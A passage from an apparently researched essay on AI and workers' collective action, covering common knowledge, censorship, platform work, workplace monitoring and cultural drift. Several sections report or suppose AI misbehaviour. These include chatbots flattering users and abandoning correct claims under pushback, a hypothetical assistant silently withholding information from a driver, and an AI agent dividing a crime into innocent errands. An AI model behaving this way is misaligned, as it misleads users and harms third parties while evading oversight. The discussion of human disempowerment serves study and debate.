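which means that s must be at least 86%. Every worker may in fact have received the message, yet all of them will stay at work if each guesses that only half have. Everyone knows about the 70%, but it is not common knowledge.

Workers would learn more about what their coworkers know from a notice on the canteen wall or an item on the television news than from the assistants, because anyone who sees the notice or the news item can expect that others have seen it too. Chwe described the same effect in rallies and advertisements.

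A chatbot's answer gives its reader little idea of what other people have been told, because answers depend on who asks and how. A NATO research centre studied 31,739 AI answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. UA.News' *In Latvia, 34.6% of AI responses in Russian cited hostile sources* reports that only 4% of the answers in Latvian cited sources that the centre classified as hostile, such as Russian state media. (The centre cautioned that this does not prove that the AI systems repeat disinformation.) Two dockers in Riga who asked the same question, one in Russian and one in Latvian, might therefore get answers that cite quite different sources.

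A user's opinions can also change what an AI model tells them. A study by UNESCO and University College London found that AI models repeatedly retreated from correct statements about climate change when users objected, according to Omni's *Studie*. If models did the same with questions about work, a worker who doubted that the employer was vulnerable to a strike and one who was sure of it could both be told they were right.

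Having the assistants confirm that they received each other's messages would help less than one might expect. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a similar case in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Suppose one crew learns of something that would make a joint walkout worthwhile. Its assistant automatically informs a second crew's assistant, which automatically confirms, and so on, but every message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Either crew would lose more by walking out alone than it would gain from a successful joint walkout.

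If the first crew gets no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at about 50.3%, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. The second crew therefore probably knows nothing, so the first crew stays at work. If the second crew received the message but got no reply to its confirmation, the confirmation was probably lost. The first crew would then have heard nothing and stayed at work, so the second crew stays at work too. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. Few people would follow it that far, and Rubinstein himself doubted that they would. But if both crews hear one announcement in the same room, neither has to wonder whether the other heard it.

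The damage that private AI answers do to common knowledge depends on what they replace. If workers still meet in the canteen and share a group chat, an assistant only adds information. Social media feeds were already personalised before chatbots existed, and only 1% of people rely mainly on AI for news, so AI could explain only a small part of any loss of common knowledge so far. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers both the worry that highly personalised chatbot news could splinter public discussion and the possibility that chatbots expose people to a wider range of views.

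### What censors remove

Research on China suggests that someone who wants to prevent joint action can still let people complain. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which posts had disappeared.

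Censors had removed about 13% of the posts. Posts that harshly criticised leaders and policies were no more likely to disappear than others. Posts about events that might bring people together were much more likely to disappear, even if they supported the government. One such event was a rush to buy salt in 2011, after a rumour that its iodine protected against radiation from the Fukushima nuclear disaster. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the censors wanted to stop people from acting together. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky later argued that much of the surviving criticism came from consultations in which the government had asked for comments, so censors may be less tolerant of criticism than the original study suggests.

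An AI assistant could follow the same policy less visibly. It might sympathise with a driver and help her write an angry complaint about her shifts, but never mention that drivers at three other depots have the same problem. She would not know that anything was missing, whereas people whose posts disappear can notice and tell others. This case is hypothetical, and an assistant her employer provided would be more likely to behave this way than one she chose herself.

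News of a strike can help strikes spread to other cities. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, to study protests and strikes between 2009 and 2017. As Weibo grew, strikes spread more between cities whose users often shared one another's posts. Hardly any posts helped to organise a strike, so people seem to have responded to the news that others had acted. This fits Granovetter's account, in which people join once they see that enough others have.

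News about other workers might spread less through chatbots than through social media. The Reuters Institute observes that people often come across news on social media by accident but use chatbots for news more deliberately. A taxi driver scrolling through a feed may see that drivers in another city are on strike, but he can't ask a chatbot about a strike he has never heard of.

Access to information also does little for people who don't look for it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Students started reading uncensored news when the researchers temporarily encouraged them with quizzes and rewards, and they kept reading it afterwards. Reading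 it changed their knowledge, their political attitudes and what they said they planned to do, but they passed on only a little of what they learned to their roommates.

Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that an AI-run institution could publish full records of how it makes decisions without much risk that its workers would read them, and that a union could change this by giving members a reason to look. The participants were students at elite universities with good career prospects under the existing system, so workers with a grievance might be more curious.

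### AI as an aid to organising

AI could also help workers coordinate, for example by translating for them. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news already do so partly to have it translated into their preferred language. In a meat-packing plant whose workers speak six languages, AI translation could let everyone follow the same meeting. A small union without lawyers or press officers could use AI to draft leaflets, summarise a contract or prepare questions for management.

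AI may help people work out what they agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then chose the statement with the strongest predicted support. Members criticised it, and the system revised it.

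Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members agreed more after the process than before. The human mediators were participants in the study, so the result does not show that AI is better than an experienced negotiator. The participants also didn't talk to one another. Union members could use such a system to write a joint demand and then vote on it openly, which would show each member how many others supported it.

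*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment in Germany by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, found that people were less willing to join discussions run by AI and expected them to be worse. Workers with a complaint about an AI-run employer might be even warier.

A more ambitious use would be to collect conditional pledges. Each worker could privately pledge to strike if 60% of the workforce did, and the system would keep the pledges secret until enough people had made them, then notify everyone at once. Nobody would risk striking with only a few others, and workers would see the discontent they had hidden from one another. The list of names would also be valuable to the employer, so workers would have to trust whoever ran the system.

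In an earlier example, a worker gained 6 from joining a successful strike, lost 4 from joining a failed one, and gained 5 from staying at work while a strike succeeded. If everyone who pledges keeps their word, a strike can no longer fail for lack of numbers, so the possible loss of 4 disappears. When enough others pledge, a worker gets 6 by pledging and 5 by not pledging, so everyone should pledge. But if staying at work during a successful strike were worth 7, each worker would rather let others pledge, so free-riding would remain a problem even though the system removes uncertainty about colleagues.

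### Whether loyal assistants would solve the problem

In a more optimistic future, every worker would have a completely loyal AI, far more capable than today's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, understands Kulveit and colleagues to think that people could lose control even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented their interests and managed their property. He doubts that people would lose control in that case. Another critic argues that the right kind of AI would be like artificial legs, which make a person more capable, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* seems to describe something more like a sedan chair, in which others do the carrying.

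Duvenaud confirmed Greenblatt's understanding of his claim that fully loyal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective-action problems in people's favour, though he said he was not certain. He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also compete to make irreversible threats first, or refuse to share power because they expect to lose out later. He also compares people to monkeys whose forest borders a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates, but the advocates gradually lose influence because they can't create wealth as freely as humans who have no monkeys to look after.

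Physical workers are better off than the monkeys as long as the city needs their labour. That need would give their advocates something to bargain with, and Greenblatt's view is most convincing here. With such assistants, 2,000 power workers might learn within an hour who was willing to strike and on what terms, which might take human organisers months.

But assistants that are each loyal to their own user can fail the workforce as a whole. If staying at work during a successful strike is worth 7 to a worker and joining is worth 6, an assistant serving only its user's interests would advise her to stay at work. Her colleagues' assistants would give the same advice, so nobody would strike and all the workers would get nothing. The assistants could avoid this by agreeing on a strike that goes ahead only if everybody joins, because each worker's choice would then decide the outcome, but a single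 refusal would stop the strike.

The employer would have capable AI too. It could announce in advance that it would dismiss anyone whose assistant entered such an agreement, or pay a few workers to refuse. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues found in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) that some AI models got much better deals for their users than others when they bargained with each other in simulated purchases. A worker whose assistant was loyal but weaker than her employer's could end up with a worse agreement than she would have reached in a union meeting, and still believe her assistant had done its best.

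## Fragmented employment, algorithmic management and monitoring

A mass meeting or a notice on the canteen wall shows workers what their colleagues know. But many physical workers have no canteen and have never met the people whose work depends on theirs. Fragmented employment splits work among subcontractors, agencies, platforms and single tasks, so that people doing related work share no employer or workplace. Algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, times and rates work and disciplines workers, makes this splitting cheaper because nobody has to be on site to supervise. It also records in detail what each worker does.

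### Splitting up a warehouse

Suppose 1,000 people load parcels at a warehouse for one employer, under one union contract that forbids strikes until it expires. When it does, they can all walk out together. Each can see how many others are at the gate, and they all know that no parcels will leave without them.

The owner then hands the loading over to ten contractors with 100 workers each. The workers still share a building, but their new employers can't offer them much, because the owner decides what to pay for the loading and a contractor that raised wages alone might lose the business. The union contracts also expire on different dates. If the workers of k contractors are on strike, the other crews can cover for them by each increasing their work by

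k / (10 − k)

That is 11% when one contractor's workers are out, 25% when two are and 43% when three are. If the remaining crews can manage 25% extra, a strike does no damage until it reaches a third contractor. But ten three-year contracts spread evenly over time expire 3.6 months apart, so no three expire together unless unions arrange it. (The United Auto Workers did arrange it. Its contracts with the three big Detroit carmakers end on 30 April 2028, and it has asked other unions to choose the same date.)

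Joining a strike that fails is riskier if the contractors hire through agencies. An agency can stop calling a striker without dismissing her, so she has no dismissal to contest.

Platform work also removes the shared workplace. Couriers wait in cars or on street corners while an app offers jobs to one of them at a time, often at a price the others can't see. In Granovetter's model, workers decide whether to join a strike based on how many others already have. A courier deciding whether to log off in protest can't see how many others have logged off, although the company can.

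People hired for single tasks may not know what the work is for. Someone paid to photograph a shopfront doesn't know who wants the picture or whether anything would stop if nobody took it, whereas a docker knows that the ship can't leave until it's unloaded.

Splitting work among contractors can also increase workers' leverage. Beverly Silver argued in *Forces of Labor* that factories which keep few spare parts are easier to disrupt, because a stoppage at one supplier soon halts the factories it supplies. If only one contractor can repair the warehouse's conveyor belts, its thirty mechanics can stop the loading without help from workers at the other firms. The arithmetic above favours the owner only while the contractors are interchangeable.

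### Union membership and the law on sympathy strikes

Unions are the usual way for workers to coordinate across employers, but in most private industries few workers belong to one. In the United States, 10.0% of employees were union members in 2025, half the 1983 rate, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. It was 1.8% in restaurants and bars and 1.6% in agriculture, but 13.6% in transport and warehousing and 17.8% in utilities, so some of the industries where a stoppage would do the most damage are among the better organised. Comparisons with earlier years are slightly unreliable because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data for October.

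These percentages leave out the self-employed, including couriers whom platforms classify as independent contractors, so the transport figures probably overstate the share of people moving goods who belong to a union.

*Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026), an official bulletin, reports that union membership rose by 192,000 to 6.6 million in 2025, and that the share of employees in a union rose from 22.0% to 22.4%. The TUC, the federation of British unions, calls the increase in members the largest annual rise since the current records began in 1995. Men accounted for about 80% of the increase.

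The law often stops those unions from helping one another. Britain has withheld legal protection from nearly all sympathy action since 1990. In August 2005 Gate Gourmet, which supplied British Airways (BA) with meals, dismissed more than 600 workers at Heathrow. BA had owned the catering business until 1997. Ground staff who still worked for BA, some of them relatives or neighbours of the caterers, walked out in support, and the airline cancelled hundreds of flights. The walkout was unlawful, their union had to disown it, and it ended within about a day. The ground staff had leverage and were willing to use it, but because BA had outsourced its catering, they were striking over a dispute at another company and the law did not protect them.

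The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier to strike in Britain by shortening notice periods and removing some ballot requirements, but it kept the ban on sympathy strikes. Many platform workers have even weaker rights. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that riders for the food-delivery company Deliveroo could not use the legal procedure that compels an employer to recognise a union, largely because their contracts allowed them to send a substitute to make deliveries.

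In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 bars a union from calling a strike at one company to put pressure on another. Employees may sometimes refuse to cross another union's picket line, but many union contracts take this right away. Independent contractors who agree on prices may be breaking antitrust law, because the law can treat them as separate businesses. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Seattle's plan to let ride-hailing drivers bargain together was not exempt from antitrust law. Another appeals court ruled more favourably for contractors in 2022, in a case about jockeys in Puerto Rico.

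Swedish law is much more permissive. A union may strike in sympathy with another union's lawful dispute, even while its own contract is in force. Since October 2023, mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops have been on strike for a collective agreement. Dockers refused to unload Tesla's cars, postal workers withheld its number plates and electricians stopped servicing its chargers. Tesla still had not signed after two years, so the right to strike in sympathy does not guarantee that workers will win, even though it lets them combine their leverage.

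Bargaining over new technology is hard even for a strong union at a single employer. Marty Manley, a former union organiser and US labour official, points out in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank, that a new tool usually affects a whole industry, but American law at best lets unions bargain with one company at a time. Unionised companies are therefore reluctant to bargain over new technology, because they are wary of their competitors. He suggests boards that set standards for a whole industry. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a levy that would give every worker a fund to spend on union membership, legal help or training, mainly to help those with little power in any one workplace.

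Contract cleaners in Los Angeles dealt with a similar problem around 1990. Building owners had replaced directly employed cleaners with contractors who could undercut any firm that recognised a union. The Service Employees International Union demonstrated against the owners, who paid the contractors, and got contractors to sign agreements that took effect only once most of their competitors had signed too, so that no contractor had to raise wages alone. Such an agreement could in principle also cover how much an AI system may decide, provided the union could reach all the competing companies.

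### Hired by an AI agent for one errand

The most fragmented form of employment so far is a market where AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can hire people for single errands. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, a customer describes a task, the place and the proof required. The customer or the AI agent then chooses a person, who does the job, sends the proof and is paid. The site lists more than 787,000 profiles.

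Semafor reported that early advertisements included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and that an AI agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged that the platform was probably a gimmick. According to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, more than 160,000 people had signed up when only 81 AI agents were posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent.

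*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the most careful count, covering every listing that searches of RentAHuman and one similar site returned on 31 May. Of the 981 listings, 779 advertised an actual task. Two people independently coded what each listing required, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 48.5% of the listings required physical action, 37.1% required a photo as proof, 30.9% required proof of identity, and 19.4% required work, evidence or availability on repeated occasions.

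Only 72 of the 779 listings had a label naming an AI agent or bot as the customer, and these came from just 20 displayed names. So people seem to do most of the hiring, even on a site built for AI agents to hire them. Agent-labelled listings more often involved physical action than human-labelled ones (75.0% against 44.7%) and more often involved recurring monitoring (38.9% against 17.3%). But when the name that posted the most agent-labelled jobs is excluded, monitoring was less common in the agent-labelled listings (8.3% against 16.6%). YeckehZaare chose the main comparison after looking at the data and treats the pattern as a hypothesis.

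The labels may be wrong. Customers or platforms supply them, and some displayed names are labeled human in one listing and agent in another. A worker would have no reliable way to find out whether she was taking orders from a person or a machine.

AI systems have also hired people for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to run a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two. Some applicants reportedly did not realise the interviewer was an AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* Tom Ryan of RetailWire reports that Luna also watches the staff through the shop's security cameras.

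The shop is less AI-run than it looks. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and promises that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", at least for now. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna issued warnings and recommended the dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. A colleague who thought the dismissal unfair could still complain to a person.

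### What a worker can know from inside one task

Workers who get instructions move by move may still know a good deal about the institution. Many warehouses already use headsets that tell workers which aisle and shelf to go to and how many items to take. These workers don't choose the route and may not know who ordered the goods, but they know roughly how busy the warehouse is and who else wears a headset. If AI later directs electricians or mechanics in this way, as Forethought expects in its first stage, they would lose some of the know-how that makes them hard to replace, but they would still see the plant and one another.

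A person hired for a single errand sees much less. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that divides a crime into innocent-looking tasks and hires people to do them. These workers, at the bottom of the hierarchy, might not know they were taking part in a crime, so they might lack the intent needed for a conviction. The agent is not a legal person, and its user might not have foreseen what it would do. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and suggests closing it partly by holding users and hired workers strictly liable when the risk is common knowledge.

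Crime is the clearest example, but not the only one. Suppose an AI-run property company is trying to empty a block of flats. It hires one person to photograph the letterboxes, another to change the lock on a shared laundry room and a third to deliver envelopes. Each job is legal and takes an hour. A caretaker doing all three would probably understand the plan and might refuse. The three strangers have no reason to refuse, and if one did, the company could offer the job to someone else.

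Workers also have less leverage when they don't know how their tasks fit together. A strike works best when it stops something others need. Dockers know which cranes to stop, but people who each do one errand in a thousand don't know which errands the company can't do without. The AI system that split up the work has that information, and it could pay more for the essential errands or assign each one to several people at once.

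Workers who share a workplace can pool what they know. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put her strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison (2026). Without holding a meeting, everyone who worked there could see that the manager made mistakes and that the others had noticed.

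Scattered workers have sometimes built their own ways to share information. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for strangers, workers could not see how a customer had treated others. From 2008 they used Turkopticon, a browser tool made by Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, to rate customers and warn one another about those who refused to pay. People on RentAHuman could do the same and also compare their errands. But they would first have to suspect that the errands were connected, and people who have other jobs may not care enough to check.

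RentAHuman is tiny compared with the physical economy, and physical work can be split only so finely. A surgeon's assistant or a lift engineer can't do the job in disconnected ten-minute pieces with strangers. The company is trying larger projects, including a laundromat managed by AI, according to its page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. But the workers who are hardest to replace will probably tend to be those who know their institution well.

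### Couriers who strike without a workplace

Platform couriers often strike, so fragmentation does not prevent joint action. In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), Ya-Wen Lei compared two kinds of Chinese food courier, using 68 interviews, fieldwork and records of 87 strikes and protests. Some couriers worked through contractors, with a local station, a manager and regular hours. Others signed up through an app and worked when they liked.

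Lei found that station-based work damped down protest among couriers while app-based work encouraged it, even though the station couriers had more of what strikes traditionally relied on. Both groups resented the software's control. At the stations, contracts and managers contained complaints and left couriers less room to organise. For the app-based couriers, the technology, the legal terms and the lack of a local organisation made their grievances worse, and they had more room to build solidarity.

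One reason is that a platform gives its workers a common grievance. When a company cuts the rate per delivery, everyone on the app gets the cut at the same time. This can help workers act together, as a shared contract date would, although the company chooses the day. Personalised pay could undo the effect, because couriers whose rates fell on different days might not know about each other's cuts. Lei's records cover only disputes that came to light, in a country that does not allow independent unions, so they cannot establish how often protests would occur under other arrangements.

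The Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, compiled at the University of Leeds, counts such disputes around the world. Ioulia Bessa and colleagues used it in *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (2022), published by the International Labour Organization, and identified 1,271 protests between January 2017 and July 2020 among workers in ride-hailing, food delivery, courier services and grocery delivery. Pay was the most common cause. Workers mostly organised the protests themselves, although unions were important in some regions.

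These protests show that app workers can coordinate, but not how easily, because the Index doesn't count the times when couriers were angry and nobody acted. The protests also weren't mainly about who runs the platform.

In India, unions of app-based workers called strikes on 25 and 31 December 2025, two of the busiest days of the year, against companies including Zomato, Swiggy, Blinkit and Zepto. They wanted better pay, social security and an end to arbitrary account blocking. They also wanted the companies to stop promising delivery within ten minutes, which they said made riders take risks on the road. The unions claimed that well over 100,000 workers took part. Deepinder Goyal, whose company owns Zomato and Blinkit, said the two delivered a record 7.5 million orders on New Year's Eve, with more than 450,000 couriers at work.

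Both claims could be true, since the workforce is so large. Zomato offered couriers 120 to 150 rupees per order during the evening peak, which it described as its normal practice at festivals. Whatever the motive, higher pay can limit the effect of a strike because couriers lose more income by joining it.

In the earlier example of free-riding, a worker had to be 80% sure that a strike would succeed before she joined it. With the same gains and losses, and a bonus b for everyone who works during the strike, joining is worthwhile if

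6p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 5p + b

which means that p, the chance of success as she sees it, must be at least (4 + b) / 5. With a bonus of 1, she has to be certain, and with anything more she won't join at all. Software that raises pay wherever couriers are scarce does this automatically, and nobody has to decide to break the strike. The bonus costs the company more the longer a strike lasts, so it works better against a strike of one evening than against one of a month.

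The Indian workers nevertheless got part of what they wanted. On 13 January 2026, after the labour minister met the companies, Blinkit dropped its ten-minute delivery promise from its advertising, and its competitors were expected to do the same. The strikes were not the only cause, since politicians had also criticised the promise. The concession covered only advertising, and the unions' demands about pay and blocked accounts, where software has most control over a rider's day, remained unresolved.

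### How monitoring raises the cost of organising

A strike usually begins with conversations, and monitoring makes each one riskier. Suppose organisers at a depot of 200 people must talk privately to 120 of them, and each conversation has a 1% chance of reaching management. The chance that management hears of none is 0.99^120, or about 30%. If the risk per conversation is 5%, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and one person who held all the conversations would almost certainly be found out. If twelve people held ten conversations each at the 1% risk, management would still have about a 70% chance of learning that something was happening. But each organiser would have only about a 10% chance of exposure, and if one were exposed, the others could continue.

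An employer may be able to predict where workers will organise without listening to their conversations. In 2020 Business Insider revealed that Whole Foods, a grocery chain owned by Amazon, kept a map that scored its shops for the risk of unionisation, using data such as employee turnover, staff morale and distance to the nearest union office. Managers with such predictions can send advisers to a high-risk shop, replace an unpopular supervisor or raise pay there before anyone has signed a union card.

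In *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), Teke Wiggin studied the use of such tools during a union campaign at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. In early 2021, workers there voted by post, 1,798 to 738, against being represented by the retail union RWDSU. Labour officials ordered a second vote, largely because Amazon had arranged for a mailbox at the warehouse that could make workers think the company was overseeing the ballot. The union lost again in 2022, by 993 to 875 with 416 ballots in dispute, and in 2024 a judge ordered a third vote.

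Wiggin drew mainly on interviews to find out what algorithmic management added to the usual methods of fighting a union. Amazon could send anti-union messages through the same devices and app that workers needed to do their jobs. During the campaign, it could also ease the pressure its software put on workers, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". A company that wants to seem more reasonable before a vote can relax a productivity target for a whole warehouse by changing a setting, and tighten it again afterwards, whereas a foreman would have to be nice to people one by one.

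This is good evidence of how a company can use such tools, but a study of one warehouse can't show how many votes they changed. Amazon also held anti-union meetings, the first vote took place during the pandemic, and workers there already earned about twice the federal minimum wage. Interviews also can't easily reveal deterrence, since people who never considered organising because they expected to be watched may not mention it.

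The union vote at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse in New York suggests that monitoring alone does not decide whether a union wins. Amazon used the same devices there as in Alabama and ran a similar campaign against the union, but in April 2022 workers voted for it by 2,654 to 2,131. The organisers were current and former employees who spent months talking to colleagues in the break room and at the bus stop outside. However, New York has a much stronger union tradition than Alabama, and voting demands less of workers than striking. Amazon contested the result, and years later the workers still had no contract.

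### Facial recognition and later unrest

The best statistical evidence on monitoring and protest is about governments. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined Chinese local authorities' purchasing records with news reports of unrest. Authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Areas that had bought more of it had less unrest afterwards.

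The second finding is hard to establish, because authorities buy cameras where they expect trouble, and unrest may die down anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on police purchases. They found that weather conditions that usually go with more unrest produced less of it where the authorities had already bought more facial-recognition systems. This method comes much closer to measuring a causal effect than simply comparing places with many and few cameras.

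It still does not isolate deterrence. People might stay at home because they fear identification, which is deterrence in the strict sense. The police might also use the cameras to find and detain organisers, preventing a protest that most people would have joined. Or they might reach a gathering sooner and disperse it before any reporter hears of it, so reports would decline. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what residents believed about the cameras and whether they had wanted to protest.

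A credible promise of anonymity could bring back workers who stay at home out of fear, but if the authorities remove organisers, workers need many organisers who can replace one another. In February 2021, Chinese police detained Chen Guojiang, who ran chat groups with more than 14,000 couriers and had used them to publicise complaints about pay. His detention broke up much of a network that had taken him about two years to build.

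An employer's powers also differ from a government's. It can't arrest anyone, but it can see far more of a worker's day than a street camera can, and it can dismiss her for a reason unconnected with organising. Beraja and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much monitoring would deter a depot's staff. An AI-run institution would need only permission and existing equipment to have every recording reviewed. Neither Amazon in 2021 nor a Chinese police station in the years the study covered could do this cheaply.

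Heavy monitoring has not always prevented workers from acting. In November 2022, workers at Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, many of them recent recruits, confronted police over bonuses that they said the company had promised and then changed. They were closely watched, with cameras on the site and pandemic controls on their movements. Foxconn apologised, blamed a technical error and offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to recruits who agreed to leave. The recruits had the same employer, lived in shared dormitories and had discovered the same problem with their bonuses within days of one another.

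## Cultural drift and the willingness to resist

The Foxconn recruits were ready to confront the police once they believed that the company had cheated them. Monitoring and fragmented employment make it harder for such workers to act, and cultural drift might also make them less willing to. Cultural drift is slow change in shared beliefs, values and habits, here under the influence of AI systems that make and spread culture. Three of these matter for a strike: some loyalty among workers, a memory of how to run a strike, and, when the strike is over control, a belief that humans ought to be in charge.

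### Beliefs that need people to carry them

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas, customs and values spread when people copy them, and the ones people copy more become more common. Some, such as recipes and good ways to settle disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses, as a parasite exploits its host.

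Until now, even parasitic customs have needed people to practise them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm such customs could do, because a community badly weakened by its customs tended to lose out to other communities, and its customs disappeared with it. The limit was always loose. Foot-binding, for example, crippled Chinese women for centuries without bringing down the society that practised it.

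AI could loosen the limit further, since AI systems can write, recommend and repeat an idea whether or not anyone still believes it. These systems may also favour ideas that are easy for AI to reproduce. An early example of something spreading partly through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm.

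They also worry that AI could produce propaganda, fake videos and charming artificial partners faster than people develop "cultural antibodies", the shared understanding that lets a society recognise a new danger and cope with it. For example, people gradually learned to distrust spam emails and to worry about addictive social media.

This argument rests on an analogy with biology, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how fast cultural antibodies form. They also point out that cultural change is hard to judge because culture shapes what people want. Workers who have come to prefer AI managers may not think they have lost anything. An observer could reply that they would object if they remembered the alternative, but that is hard to prove.

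### Loyalty to fellow workers

Workers who refuse to cross a colleague's picket line often know the colleague from swapping shifts, covering for each other's mistakes, and making up after quarrels. AI could weaken this loyalty by making people less willing to make up after a quarrel, or by giving them fewer reasons to talk.

Research on flattering chatbots bears on the quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

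Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from the rest.

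| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

Flattery had much the same effect whether the reply was warm or cold, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues gave a possible explanation, that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

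Suppose two crews fell out because one worked through the last strike. Before the next strike, someone has to apologise or at least start a conversation. If members of both crews ask a chatbot about the dispute and it assures them that they behaved reasonably, that conversation becomes less likely. But the same chatbot would also side with a worker against her manager, and could leave her surer that the company had treated her unfairly. Flattery could therefore both divide workers and strengthen their grievances, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments cannot show which effect would be larger. The effect they measured was also smallest in the most realistic experiment, and all three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they had read or chatted.

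*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found subtler effects. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day or used no AI. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it less likely that flattery turns people against one another, though it may still leave them surer of themselves.

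### Fewer questions for the person at the next bench

The best evidence on social contact comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

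The two-week group reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact than the one-day group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Loneliness fell by a further 0.10 standard deviations, and the gap remained two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Time spent working did not change significantly.

Few of these people had used ChatGPT for company, and about 84% said they used it most often for practical tasks. But some of those tasks had evidently replaced conversations. In about 8% of the comments from the two-week group, participants mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

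A mechanic who gets instructions from an AI through a headset has less reason to ask the woman at the next bench how to free a seized valve. If small favours like this build trust between colleagues, a company could lose some of that trust without anyone intending it. But Zhao and colleagues did not study mechanics. Their participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been less attached to it than most heavy users, and they knew which group they were in.

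Trials of AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, have not found that the companions reduce human contact overall. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had people chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people among the 183 participants.

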